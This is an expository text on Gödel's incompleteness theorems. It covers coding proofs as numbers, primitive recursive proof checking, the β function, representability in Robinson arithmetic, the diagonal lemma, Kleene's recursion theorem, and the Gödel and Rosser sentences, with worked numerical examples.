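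Six axioms of Peano arithmetic are single sentences, so the checker compares n with their six Gödel numbers. For induction, it searches for the code a of a formula φ and the code v of a variable. It builds φ(0) and φ(x') by substitution, assembles the induction axiom for φ, and compares its code with n. Since φ is part of the axiom, a is smaller than n. Axiom(n) holds if n passes any of these tests.

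Modus ponens leads from φ and (φ→ψ) to ψ. If x codes a list of formulas, its i-th line follows by modus ponens when there are earlier lines j and k such that

entry(x, k) = imp(entry(x, j), entry(x, i)).

Call this relation ModusPonens(x, i). The other rule puts "for every v" in front of an earlier line, so Generalisation(x, i) holds when entry(x, i) = all(v, entry(x, j)) for some variable v and some j < i. The whole checker is then:

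Proof(x) = Seq(x), and for every i from 1 to len(x): Axiom(entry(x, i)), or ModusPonens(x, i), or Generalisation(x, i)

Prf(x, y) = Proof(x), and entry(x, len(x)) = y

Every search in the construction has a bound:

| The checker looks for | Bound | Why it is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| The next prime after p | p! + 1 | All its prime factors are larger than p |
| The exponent of a prime q in x | x | qʸ is always greater than y |
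| The length of the sequence x | x | The n-th prime is greater than n |
| A part of the expression x | x | Moving the part to the front puts its exponents on smaller primes |
| A formation sequence for x, which has k symbols | p(k) to the power k × x | It needs at most k entries, none greater than x |
| The premises of line i | i | Premises come before the conclusion |

Open Logic Project also builds checkers for proofs written as trees instead of lists, where the code of a proof contains the codes of the smaller proofs of its premises. The checker no longer has to find the premises, but a smaller proof must be repeated each time the larger proof uses its conclusion. In natural deduction, where proofs can make and later discharge assumptions, the checker must also track which assumptions are still open. The relation between a proof and its conclusion is primitive recursive in every case.

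### Gödel's forty-six definitions

Gödel's list of definitions takes up about five pages of the 1931 paper. It begins with divisibility and reaches the n-th prime at number 5, concatenation at 8, numerals at 17, formulas at 23, substitution at 31 and axioms at 42. Number 44 defines a proof, and number 45 defines "x is a proof of the formula y". Some of the definitions have no counterpart above, because Gödel's system had variables for numbers, classes of numbers, classes of such classes, and so on.

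The first forty-five definitions are primitive recursive. Gödel explains in a footnote that he bounded the searches only to ensure this, and that removing the bounds would almost never change which numbers satisfy a definition. Number 46 defines "x is a provable formula" as "there is a y that is a proof of x". It has no bound, and Gödel remarks that it is the only one of the forty-six that he cannot assert to be recursive. He does not claim that a bounded definition is impossible, but the later proof that provability is undecidable shows that it is, if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Provability is also the only undecidable entry in the modern list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

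### Checking a three-line proof

Let A be 0=0 and let B be (0=0→0=0). The list

1. A
2. (A→B)
3. B

is a proof of B. Line 1 has the form t=t, and line 2 has the form ψ→(χ→ψ), with 0=0 for both ψ and χ. The codes of the lines are

a = 2430
b = imp(a, c), about 2.6 × 10⁷⁶
c = imp(a, a), about 1.1 × 10³³

and the code of the proof is x = 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ, a number with about 1.2 × 10⁷⁶ digits. We can still follow what the checker does with it.

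The exponents of 2, 3 and 5 in x are positive and all later exponents are zero, so x codes a sequence of length 3. The exponent of 2 is 2430. The checker searches for a term code t with t ⌢ 2⁵ ⌢ t = 2430 and finds t = 2, the code of 0, so line 1 is an axiom. The exponent of 3 is b. The checker searches for two formula codes that fit the scheme ψ→(χ→ψ) and finds 2430 for both, so line 2 is also an axiom.

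The exponent of 5 is c, which fails every axiom test, so the checker tries the rules. For modus ponens, it can test four pairs of earlier lines. Taking line 1 as both premises fails because imp(a, c) is not a. Taking line 1 as the first premise and line 2 as the second succeeds because imp(a, c) = b. Every line has now passed, so Proof(x) holds.

The last test compares the exponent of 5 with y. Prf(x, c) is true, but Prf(x, 2430) is false because 0=0, the formula with code 2430, is not the last line, even though it is provable and appears in the list. The order of the lines also matters. The number 2ᶜ × 3ᵇ × 5ᵃ codes the list B, (A→B), A, which fails at the first line because B is not an axiom and there are no earlier lines to justify it.

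### Why this class of functions is useful

The definition of a primitive recursive function makes it evident that the function always halts, which is not guaranteed for an arbitrary program. Peano arithmetic can prove that each primitive recursive function has a value for every input. Suppose f is defined by primitive recursion from g and h, which always have values. Then f(0, x) has a value because g does, and if f(n, x) has a value, so does f(n + 1, x), because h does. By induction, f(n, x) has a value for every n. The same argument works for each function in turn, from the basic functions up to Prf.

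Some computable functions that always halt are not primitive recursive. A program can list definitions of all the primitive recursive functions of one input, as f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. The function D(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 is computable and always halts, but it differs from each fₙ at the input n, so it is not primitive recursive.

The best-known example is the Ackermann function, after the logician Wilhelm Ackermann. Logicians usually give it in a simplified form with two inputs, which Smith calls the Ackermann–Péter function:

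A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

The computation always ends, because each step either lowers the first input or keeps it the same and lowers the second. But the values grow extremely fast as m increases. A(1, n) is n + 2, A(2, n) is 2n + 3, and A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. A(4, n) is 3 less than a stack of n + 3 twos, each the exponent of the one below. A(4, 1) is 65,533, and A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits.

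For any fixed m, A(m, n) is a primitive recursive function of n. Every primitive recursive function of n stays below A(m, n) for some fixed m, because its definition contains a finite number of nested loops. If A(n, n) were primitive recursive, there would be an m such that A(n, n) < A(m, n) for every n. Setting n = m would give A(m, m) < A(m, m), which is impossible.

Peano arithmetic also proves that the Ackermann function always has a value, but the proof needs induction on the more complicated statement that A(m, n) has a value for every n. If we allow induction only for Σ1 formulas, every program that the resulting theory proves to halt on all inputs computes a primitive recursive function.

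Proof checking needs only a small part of the class of primitive recursive functions. All the bounds in the table come from a fixed number of multiplications, factorials and exponentiations, so for large n they are far below A(4, n). A practical checker would not carry out these searches, because trying every number below the 76-digit four-bit code of the proof of 1 + 1 = 2 is infeasible. It would instead read the proof's symbols directly and compare the lines, which takes time polynomial in the length of the proof. The definitions use searches because this keeps the definitions short and makes it easy to prove that the searches always end.

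### Axioms that a program can only list

The checker needs a test for whether a sentence is an axiom, but some theories come only with a program that lists their axioms. For example, one theory of arithmetic takes as axioms all the theorems of set theory that concern only natural numbers. A program can list these by generating the theorems of set theory and keeping those about natural numbers, but there is no obvious way to tell that a sentence will never appear on the list.

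William Craig found a way around this in 1953. Suppose the listing program prints the sentence A at its s-th step. Instead of A, we take as an axiom the sentence

A ∧ A ∧ … ∧ A, with s copies of A.

The new sentence and A imply each other, so the new axioms have the same consequences as the old ones. To test whether a given sentence is a new axiom, a program checks whether the sentence consists of s copies of some sentence A, then runs the listing program for s steps and checks whether it prints A at step s. If the sentence can be divided into equal copies in more than one way, the program tries each way, and there are finitely many because s cannot exceed the length of the sentence.

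The test is even primitive recursive, because the length of the sentence limits how many steps the program has to simulate. Open Logic Project notes that the stages of a computation can be coded as numbers, just as formulas can, so each simulated step is an operation on codes. The trick works for any set of sentences that a program can list. *Craig's Theorem* notes that such a set need not be decidable. The logical truths of a language with a single two-place predicate are an example.

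Craig's axioms don't help with finding proofs. If the original program lists every theorem of a theory, then each theorem, repeated some number of times, becomes an axiom, and the theorem's proof only removes the repetitions. To find the right number of repetitions, one still has to run the original program until it lists the theorem.

### Listing theorems and stopping early

Given Prf, a very short program can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic. It tests Proof(x) for x = 0, 1, 2, ... and prints the formula with code entry(x, len(x)) whenever the test succeeds. Every theorem appears infinitely often, because adding unnecessary axioms to the start of a proof gives another proof of the same formula.

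How soon the program finds a proof depends on the Gödel numbering. With prime powers, the first proof it would find is the one-line proof of 0 = 0, whose code is 2²⁴³⁰, too large for any computer to count to. With four bits per symbol, the same proof has the code 5,405 and the program reaches it almost immediately, but the code of the five-line proof of 1 + 1 = 2 is still too large to reach.

If we stop the program at a number n, we get a relation that is always decidable:

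Provable by stage n(y) = there is an x ≤ n such that Prf(x, y).

To decide whether the formula with code y is provable by stage n, we search the codes up to n for a proof of it. This search is bounded, so the relation is primitive recursive in n and y. In the four-bit code, 0=0 becomes provable at stage 5,405 and remains provable at every later stage. A formula is provable exactly when it is provable by some stage. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a program can confirm for any given n that no proof of 0 = 0' has a code up to n, but consistency requires this for every n.

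Choosing n as a computable function of y does not help either. Suppose some computable function f were large enough that every theorem with code y had a proof with code at most f(y). A program could decide whether y is provable by computing f(y) and checking every number up to it. But provability in Peano arithmetic is undecidable if the theory is consistent, so no such f exists. Even with the bound A(y, y), some theorems would have no proof small enough for the search to find.

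## Expressing the proof checker inside arithmetic

The definition of Prf uses exponents, factorials and loops, but the language of Peano arithmetic has symbols only for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and its formulas can't contain loops. To express Prf in this language, we have to replace each loop with a condition that its result satisfies.

A loop passes through a sequence of values. The loop that computes 2³ passes through 1, 2, 4 and 8, so we can express 2³ = 8 by saying that some sequence starts with 1, doubles at each of three steps and ends in 8. Since PA has variables only for numbers, we also need to store the sequence in numbers. The prime-power code does this, but reading it takes exponents, which we are trying to express. Smith notes that adding a sign for exponentiation to the language would remove the difficulty, but he does without it so that the incompleteness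 theorems apply even to theories whose language has only addition and multiplication. In 1931 Gödel found a code that needs only those two operations.

### Storing a sequence in two numbers

Gödel's β function takes three inputs:

β(c, d, i) = the remainder of c on division by 1 + (i + 1)d.

The numbers c and d store the sequence, and i picks out an entry, counting from 0. For example, c = 1522 and d = 6 store the sequence (3, 1, 2):

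| i | Divisor | Division | β(1522, 6, i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1522 = 7 × 217 + 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 13 | 1522 = 13 × 117 + 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 1522 = 19 × 80 + 2 | 2 |

The pair does not record where the sequence ends, so we have to know how many entries to read. If we read one too many, we get β(1522, 6, 3) = 22, which is not part of the sequence.

Every finite sequence has such a pair. To find d, let u be the largest number among the entries and the length of the sequence, and let d = u!. For (3, 1, 2), u is 3 and d is 6. Every divisor is then greater than every entry, so each entry is a possible remainder. No two divisors share a prime factor. Suppose a prime p divided both 1 + ad and 1 + bd, where a < b and neither exceeds the length of the sequence. Then p would divide their difference, (b − a)d. Since p is prime, it would divide b − a or d. But b − a is less than u, so it is a factor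 of d = u!. In either case p would divide d, so dividing 1 + ad by p would leave the remainder 1, which contradicts the assumption.

The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a suitable c. If no two divisors share a prime factor, then for any remainders we choose, each smaller than its divisor, some number leaves those remainders. We can prove this by counting. The divisors here are 7, 13 and 19, and their product is 1729. If two different numbers from 0 to 1728 left the same three remainders, their difference would be a multiple of 7, 13 and 19, and therefore of 1729, but it is too small for that. So these 1729 numbers leave 1729 different lists of remainders. There are only 7 × 13 × 19 possible lists, which is also 1729, so each of them occurs, including (3, 1, 2). The same argument works for any number of divisors.

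We can also calculate c directly. The number 988 leaves remainder 1 on division by 7 and is a multiple of 13 and 19. The number 1197 leaves 1 on division by 13 and 0 for the other two divisors, and 1274 leaves 1 on division by 19 and 0 for the others. So 3 × 988 + 1 × 1197 + 2 × 1274 = 6709 leaves the remainders 3, 1 and 2. Subtracting 1729 three times gives 1522, which leaves the same remainders.

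In the language of arithmetic, "β(c, d, i) = y" becomes

∃q ≤ c (c = (1 + (i + 1) × d) × q + y ∧ y ≤ (i + 1) × d).

Here q is the quotient, and the second condition makes y smaller than the divisor. The formula x ≤ y is short for ∃z (z + x = y).

Zach (2019), in *Incompleteness and Computability*, emphasises that the result about β guarantees only that every sequence has a code from which β can recover the entries. This is enough for a formula that begins "there are c and d such that", but the result gives no way to join two sequences or to compute a sequence's code from its entries. Zach also combines c and d into one number with Cantor's pairing function, so that 1522 and 6 become 1,169,678. Mathlib's *Gödel's Beta Function Lemma* contains a proof checked in Lean. The library already had a code for lists, but its contributors defined β separately because β is easier to prove definable in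 arithmetic.

### From loops to formulas

We can now express "xⁿ = y" without a sign for exponentiation:

∃c∃d [β(c, d, 0) = 1 ∧ ∀i < n (β(c, d, i + 1) = β(c, d, i) × x) ∧ β(c, d, n) = y].

The three conditions require the stored sequence to start with 1, each step to multiply by x, and entry n to be y. For 2³ = 8, the numbers c = 43,058 and d = 6 satisfy all three, because 43,058 leaves the remainders 1, 2, 4 and 8 on division by 7, 13, 19 and 25. The general recipe gives d = 8! = 40,320, but a smaller d often works. No c and d satisfy the conditions for the false equation 2³ = 9, because any sequence that starts with 1 and doubles three times ends at 8.

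The same pattern expresses any function f defined by primitive recursion. If f(0) = a and f(n + 1) = h(n, f(n)), then f(n) = y exactly when some stored sequence has a as entry 0, h(i, entry i) as entry i + 1 for each i < n, and y as entry n. Composition is simpler. If G and H express g and h, then ∃z (H(x, z) ∧ G(z, y)) expresses "g(h(x)) = y". The basic functions have short formulas, such as y = Sx for successor. These patterns together give a formula for every primitive recursive function, and so for the relation Prf.

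These formulas can all take the Σ1 form, with "there is" in front of a condition that a bounded search can check. In the formula for xⁿ = y, the search is bounded because no remainder of c is larger than c. If the step function h itself needs stored sequences, each step has its own c and d. There are only finitely many steps, so some number w is at least as large as every one of these c's and d's. We can put "there is a w" at the front and search for each step's c and d only up to w.

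### Expressing and representing

A formula φ(x) expresses a property of numbers if, for every number n, the sentence φ(n) is true exactly when n has the property. We get φ(n) by replacing x with the numeral for n. Whether a formula expresses a property depends on which sentences are true, not on any axioms.

A formula represents a property in a theory if the theory proves φ(n) for every n that has the property and ¬φ(n) for every n that lacks it. For a function f, the theory must prove φ(n, m) whenever f(n) = m, and must also prove that m is the only such value:

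∀y (φ(n, y) → y = m).

Even in a sound theory, a formula can express a property without representing it. Let G be a true sentence that PA does not prove. The formulas x = x and x = x ∧ G both hold of every number. PA proves every instance of the first but none of the second, because each instance of the second implies G.

The difference leads to two versions of the first incompleteness theorem. *Arithmetical Definability* explains that the version about theories whose theorems are all true needs only a formula that expresses the right relation. The version Gödel emphasised concerns what a theory proves, and it needs a formula that represents the relation in the theory. In its modern form, this version assumes only that the theory is consistent.

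### What Robinson arithmetic can prove

Robinson arithmetic (Q), which lacks induction, cannot prove many simple general facts. Zach gives the examples that no number is its own successor and that x + y always equals y + x. Q cannot prove the first because all its axioms hold in a structure where it is false. This structure consists of the natural numbers and one extra element a that is its own successor (a = Sa), with suitable rules for adding and multiplying a.

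Q can carry out any particular calculation. It proves 2 + 2 = 4 from the two addition axioms, and multiplication works the same way. It also proves that 2 is not 5. If SS0 = SSSSS0, then removing two successor signs from each side gives 0 = SSS0, which contradicts the axiom that 0 is not a successor.

For each particular n, Q also proves that the only numbers below n are 0, 1, …, n − 1, so it can settle a claim about all numbers below n by checking n cases. For example, to prove that some prime is greater than 10, we can choose 11 and show that no two numbers below 11 have the product 11. Each number is one of 0, 1, …, 10, so there are 121 products, and Q proves that none of them is 11. It follows by logic that there is a prime greater than 10.

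This argument works for every true Σ1 sentence. If "some number has property P" is true, we choose a number n that has P. Checking this requires only calculations and bounded searches, so Q proves that n has P, and therefore that some number does. Q thus proves every true Σ1 sentence, a fact known as Σ1-completeness. It also proves no false ones, because all its axioms are true. Every theory that contains Q, including PA, is Σ1-complete as well. (For each Σ1 sentence σ, PA even proves that if σ is true then PA proves σ, but showing this requires induction inside PA.)

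If a Π1 sentence is false, it has a counterexample, and checking that counterexample gives a refutation of the sentence in Q. Goldbach's conjecture is a Π1 sentence, so a proof that PA neither proves nor refutes it would also show that it is true.

Σ1-completeness gives half of what representing Prf requires, namely that Q proves Prf(m, n) whenever it is true. When Prf(m, n) is false, the checker outputs "no", and Q proves that "no" is an output. To conclude that "yes" is not an output, Q must also prove that the checker has only one output. This is hard without induction, because Q would have to rule out nonstandard numbers c and d that store a second sequence with a different ending.

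Zach avoids this problem by replacing "some number stores a correct sequence" with "s is the least number that stores a correct sequence". Suppose the true least number is 500, and some b also meets this description. Q proves that every number is less than 500, equal to 500, or greater than 500. If b were less than 500, it would be one of 0, 1, …, 499, and Q proves that none of these stores a correct sequence. If b were greater than 500, it would not be the least, because 500 also stores a correct sequence. So b is 500, and the output is the one stored in 500.

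With this change, Q represents every primitive recursive function, including the one that checks proofs. It also represents every computable function, because a formula can express in the same way an unbounded search for the least number with some property. Every function that Q represents is computable. If φ represents f in Q, a program can find f(n) by listing the theorems of Q until it reaches one of the form φ(n, m), and then outputting m. This procedure also works for PA and any other consistent theory whose proofs a program can check, so stronger theories of this kind represent no functions that Q does not.

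### Provable and unprovable sentences

Let □φ be the sentence ∃x Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝), which expresses that PA proves φ. If PA does prove φ, then some number n codes a proof. Checking that proof requires only calculation, so Q proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝), and both Q and PA prove □φ. Q proves □φ even when it cannot prove φ itself.

If PA does not prove φ, then no number codes a proof of it. Q proves this for each number separately:

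¬Prf(0, ⌜φ⌝), ¬Prf(1, ⌜φ⌝), ¬Prf(2, ⌜φ⌝), …

But ¬□φ means that no number codes a proof of φ, and these infinitely many theorems do not together constitute a proof of this. In a structure with nonstandard numbers, a nonstandard x may satisfy Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝) even though it codes no actual list of formulas.

Adding axioms to PA cannot close this gap either, as long as the new theory is consistent and a program can check its proofs. Suppose such a theory proved ¬□φ for every φ that PA does not prove. A program could then search for a proof of φ in PA and a proof of ¬□φ in the stronger theory at the same time. One search would succeed, but not both, because a proof of φ in PA would make □φ provable as well, and the stronger theory would be inconsistent. The program would therefore decide which sentences PA proves, which no program can do.

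A consistent theory that is unsound for Σ1 sentences may prove □φ even when no proof of φ exists. If PA is sound for Σ1 sentences, PA proves □φ exactly when it proves φ.

### Sentences about what a program will do

A completed run of a program resembles a proof. It is a finite list whose first line is the starting configuration (the contents of memory and the next instruction). Each later line follows from the one before by a fixed rule, and the last line is a configuration in which the program has halted. For example, if a program halves even numbers, multiplies odd numbers by 3 and adds 1, and stops at 1, its run from 3 is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

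The logician Stephen Kleene used such lists to define a relation between three numbers. If we number all programs, T(e, n, s) holds when s codes a complete run of program e on input n. Checking this requires only bounded searches, so T is primitive recursive, like Prf, and arithmetic can express it. A second primitive recursive function, U(s), reads the output from the last line of the run. This gives us sentences about programs:

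- "Program e halts on input n" is ∃s T(e, n, s).
- "Program e outputs y on input n" is ∃s (T(e, n, s) ∧ U(s) = y).

The statements that a given program halts and that φ is provable (□φ) are both Σ1 sentences, so Q proves them whenever they are true. If the program never halts, Q proves for each number s that s does not code a complete run, but it need not prove that no number does. The same asymmetry holds between □φ and ¬□φ, because a program that searches for a proof of φ halts exactly when φ is provable.

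Zach uses the T predicate to show that no program can decide which sentences are theorems of Q. Q proves "program e halts on input n" exactly when it is true, so a program that could decide this would solve the halting problem. Q has finitely many axioms, so we can join them into one sentence A. Q then proves φ exactly when A → φ is logically valid, so no program can decide which sentences are logically valid, either.

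The first incompleteness theorem for sound theories also follows without a self-referential sentence. As *Arithmetical Definability* argues, a complete and true theory of arithmetic whose axioms a program can recognise would let us decide the halting problem, because we could search for a proof that a given program halts or a proof that it does not. So if PA is sound, some program never halts even though PA cannot prove that it never halts. The argument requires multiplication. Presburger arithmetic, which lacks it, is decidable, so no formula in its language can express halting.

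We can write a sentence about a program's output without running the program, which matters when the program would take a very long time to run. Garrabrant and colleagues use "f(3) > 4" as shorthand for the claim that every x satisfying the formula for "f(3) = x" is greater than 4. Writing out this claim requires only the formula for f. They apply the shorthand to functions that always have a value. If a program never halts on input 3, no x satisfies the formula, so "f(3) > 4" and "f(3) < 4" would both be true. We can avoid this by adding the claim that the program halts.

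Proving such a sentence may not require running the program either. No computer could calculate the Ackermann value A(9, 9), but a short proof shows that it is odd. The defining equations reduce A(9, 9) to A(8, k) for some k, then to a value of the form A(7, k), and so on down to A(3, k), which is 2ᵏ⁺³ − 3 and therefore odd. Σ1-completeness guarantees only a proof that gives a number s coding the entire run and then checks each step, so finding it takes at least as much work as running the program. Predicting an output sooner requires a proof that uses general facts about the program, which Σ1-completeness does not guarantee.

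An agent that is a computer program also has a number e, so the claim that it will output 1 on input n is the arithmetical sentence

∃s (T(e, n, s) ∧ U(s) = 1).

Anyone who knows e can write this sentence and look for a proof of it before the agent produces any output. The agent can do so only if it has access to its own number. But that number depends on the whole program, including the part that would write the sentence.

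## Building sentences and programs that refer to themselves

In the codes described so far, a sentence that contains the unary numeral for n has a code far larger than n, so no sentence can contain the numeral for its own code. *Self-reference Upfront* studies numberings designed to avoid this limit, in which for every formula φ(x), some number n is the code of φ(n). Gödel's sentence refers to itself under an ordinary numbering. It contains the numeral for a smaller number and a formula that describes how to calculate the sentence's code from that number.

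### The diagonal function

If n is the code of a formula A(x), then diag(n) is the code of A(n), the sentence formed by replacing x with the numeral for n. For example, x₀=0 has the prime-power code 2,488,320, so diag(2,488,320) is the code of the false sentence 2,488,320 = 0, whose numeral for 2,488,320 is 2,488,321 symbols long.

Using num from the proof checker, and writing sub(n, t) for the substitution of the term with code t for x in formula n, we get

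diag(n) = sub(n, num(n)).

This is a composition of primitive recursive functions, so diag is primitive recursive, and some formula Diag(x, y) represents it in Robinson arithmetic (Q).

### The diagonal lemma

The diagonal lemma states that for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that Q proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The proof follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y (Diag(x, y) ∧ A(y)), which expresses that the diagonal sentence of formula x has the property A. Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k), which is ∃y (Diag(k, y) ∧ A(y)). Then:

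1. diag(k) = ⌜D⌝, because D is the result of putting the numeral for k into the formula with code k.
2. Q proves ∀y (Diag(k, y) ↔ y = ⌜D⌝), because Diag represents diag.
3. Q proves D ↔ ∃y (y = ⌜D⌝ ∧ A(y)), by using line 2 to replace Diag(k, y) in D.
4. Q proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), by logic from line 3.

The construction isn't circular, because we write B(x) first, then calculate k, and then put the numeral for k into B(x). The numeral for ⌜D⌝ appears nowhere in D. With four-bit codes and binary numerals, D is at most about thirty times as long as B(x) if x occurs only once in B(x).

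The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a version in English: "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. Preceding the quoted phrase with its own quotation produces the whole sentence, so the sentence refers to itself without using the words "this sentence".

The lemma gives a short proof that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, a result Gödel had found earlier. If a formula True(x) held for exactly the codes of true sentences, the lemma applied to ¬True(x) would give a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝). L would then be true exactly when it is not true.

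The lemma also works for several sentences at once. Heck (2007), in *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic*, states a version that produces sentences G₁, …, Gₙ, each provably equivalent to a chosen claim about the codes of all of them.

### Programs that use their own source code

Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, counts computer programs, as well as sentences, among the things that can refer to themselves. This Python program prints its own source code:

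```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores the text of the program with a gap, marked %r, where the stored text belongs. (In the stored text, \n stands for a line break and %% for a single percent sign.) The second line fills the gap with a quotation of the stored text and prints the result. The text with a gap corresponds to B(x), and filling the gap with the text's own quotation corresponds to the diagonal function. Instead of printing its text, a program can count the characters or calculate its own number.

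In 1938 Kleene proved a general result, now called the recursion theorem. For every computable function f(e, n), there is a program e that outputs f(e, n) on every input n. The proof has three steps:

1. For each program p, let s(p) be the number of the program that, on input n, runs p on the two inputs p and n. We can compute s(p) by inserting p into a fixed text.
2. Let q be a program that, on inputs p and n, calculates s(p) and then f(s(p), n).
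3. Let e = s(q). On input n, program e runs q on the inputs q and n. This calculates s(q), which is e, and then outputs f(e, n).

A programmer can therefore write a program as if it already had its own number. To build an agent that reasons about its own output, let f(e, n) be the result of this procedure: write down the sentence "program e outputs 1 on input n", search for a proof of it up to some length, and choose an output based on what the search finds. Kleene's theorem turns this into a program that searches for proofs about itself. The program stores q and calculates the rest, so it avoids storing a complete copy of its own text, which would have to contain another copy, and so on. Even with its own number, the program may need a long computation to work out what it will output. A similar theorem gives two programs that can each calculate the other's number.

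### Gödel's sentence

Let T be any theory that contains Q and whose proofs a program can check, and let Prf and □ refer to proofs in T. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) introduces Gödel's argument with the sentence "This sentence has no proof in T". Arithmetic can express "has no proof in T", but it has no word for "this". The diagonal lemma supplies what is missing. Write Prov(x) for ∃z Prf(z, x), so that □φ is Prov(⌜φ⌝). Applied to ¬Prov(x), the lemma gives a sentence G such that T proves

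G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose T proves G. Then T proves □G, because Q can check the proof. T also proves ¬□G from G and the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

Now suppose T proves ¬G. By the equivalence, T also proves □G, which says that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, there is no such proof, so T also proves ¬Prf(0, ⌜G⌝), ¬Prf(1, ⌜G⌝), and so on for every number. This is peculiar but not contradictory, because these separate theorems do not together imply ¬□G. Gödel ruled out this case by assuming ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if there is no formula A(x) for which it proves both ∃x A(x) and ¬A(n) for every number n. If T is ω-consistent, it does not prove ¬G.

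Together these arguments prove Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The proof that T does not prove G assumes only that T is consistent. The argument that T does not prove ¬G uses ω-consistency, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it needs only the special case for Σ1 sentences, which amounts to assuming that T proves no false Σ1 sentences.

*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) points out that consistency alone is not enough to ensure that a theory does not refute its Gödel sentence. Assume PA is consistent, let G be its Gödel sentence, and let T′ be PA with the extra axiom ¬G. T′ is still consistent, but it is not ω-consistent, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference Lemma* observes of theories built this way. T′ proves that PA proves G. It also proves that T′ has ¬G as an axiom, and so that T′ is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including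 its own Gödel sentence G′. But G′ is equivalent to the claim that T′ does not prove G′, so T′ refutes G′.

If T is consistent, no number codes a proof of G, so ¬□G is true, and so is G, which is equivalent to it. The theorem concerns only proofs in T, although people sometimes conclude that G is a truth no one can prove. Adding G to T as an axiom gives a theory that proves G in one line. The new theory has its own Gödel sentence, which it cannot prove if it is consistent.

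Kleene's recursion theorem lets us make the same argument about a program. Let e be a program that searches for a proof in PA that e never halts, and halts if it finds one. If such a proof existed, e would find it and halt, and PA would also prove that e halts. So if PA is consistent, e runs forever and PA cannot prove that e runs forever.

### Rosser's sentence

In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser found a sentence for which consistency is enough. He replaced Prov(x) with a formula that compares the codes of proofs:

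∃y (Prf(y, x) ∧ ∀z < y ¬Prf(z, neg(x))).

This formula expresses that x has a proof and that the negation of x has no proof with a smaller code. The diagonal lemma, applied to the negation of Rosser's formula, gives a sentence R that T proves equivalent to the claim that for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code.

Suppose T is consistent and proves R, and let n code the proof. T does not prove ¬R, so none of the numbers 0, 1, …, n − 1 codes a proof of ¬R, and T proves this for each number separately. T therefore proves that R has a proof with no smaller proof of ¬R. This contradicts R, so T is inconsistent, contrary to our assumption.

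Suppose instead that T is consistent and proves ¬R, and let n code that proof. Since T is consistent, it does not prove R, and T proves that none of 0, 1, …, n codes a proof of R. T therefore proves that any number coding a proof of R is greater than n. T also proves that n codes a proof of ¬R, so it proves that every proof of R has a smaller proof of ¬R. This statement is equivalent to R in T, so T proves R as well, and again T is inconsistent.

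In both cases, the proof in T only requires checking finitely many numbers. Nonstandard numbers can satisfy Prf(x, ⌜G⌝) without coding a proof, but they don't affect the argument because they are larger than n. If T is consistent, Rosser's formula holds of the same numbers as Prov(x), but T can prove different things about the two formulas.

Programs again give a shorter version. Let r be a program that searches for a proof in PA that r outputs 1 and for a proof in PA that it does not. If r finds the first, it outputs 0, and if it finds the second, it outputs 1. In either case PA could also prove the opposite by tracing r's run, and so would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then, r never finds either proof and runs forever, and PA neither proves nor refutes that r outputs 1.

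### No program can decide provability

Suppose T is consistent and some program decides which sentences T proves. Q represents every computable function, so there is a formula P(x) such that T proves P(⌜φ⌝) whenever T proves φ, and T proves ¬P(⌜φ⌝) whenever it does not. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence E such that T proves

E ↔ ¬P(⌜E⌝).

If T proves E, then T also proves P(⌜E⌝) and therefore ¬E, so T is inconsistent. If T does not prove E, then T proves ¬P(⌜E⌝) and therefore E, which contradicts the assumption. Both cases are impossible, so the program does not exist.

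We assume only that T is consistent and contains Q, so adding axioms to T cannot make provability decidable unless it makes T inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Q "essentially undecidable" for this reason. Incompleteness follows again, because if T were complete, we could decide whether φ is provable by searching for proofs of φ and ¬φ in parallel until we found one.

A reasoner with limited time might use a rule that sometimes gives up. Suppose the rule always stops and outputs "theorem", "not a theorem" or "undecided", and the first two outputs are always correct. We can construct a sentence on which it outputs "undecided". Let P(x) now represent "the rule outputs 'theorem' on x", and let E be the sentence that the diagonal lemma provides for ¬P(x). Because the rule always stops, T can prove whether it outputs "theorem" on E. If it did, T would prove both E and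 P(⌜E⌝), and therefore ¬E. So the rule must output something else, which means T proves ¬P(⌜E⌝), and therefore E. Since E is a theorem, "not a theorem" would be incorrect, so the rule outputs "undecided".

So every reliable stopping rule for proof search leaves some question open, and some of these questions have proofs. Anyone who runs the rule on E and sees it stop without an answer can turn the record of that run into a proof of E. A reasoner could add this step to its rule, but the improved rule would leave another provable sentence undecided.

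### Whether the sentence is about itself

Gödel wrote in 1931 that his sentence claims its own unprovability. The diagonal lemma shows only that T proves D and A(⌜D⌝) equivalent, and two sentences can be equivalent without having the same meaning. For example, PA proves both 0=0 and that 0=0 is provable, so it proves them equivalent, even though 0=0 is not about provability.

Heck describes D, the sentence that the lemma constructs, as referring to itself by description and not by name. D states that the diagonal sentence of a certain formula has the property A, and D is that diagonal sentence. Heck compares this to a sentence about "the sentence in bold italics on page 5" that is itself printed in bold italics on page 5.

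A language with a sign for the function diag allows a more direct construction. Let k be the code of A(diag(x)). Then the value of diag(k) is the code of A(diag(k)), so this sentence contains a term for its own code. Halbach (2021) suggests in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* that the logicians Georg Kreisel and Leon Henkin tacitly took a sentence to ascribe the property A to itself if it has the form A(t), where the value of t is the code of A(t).

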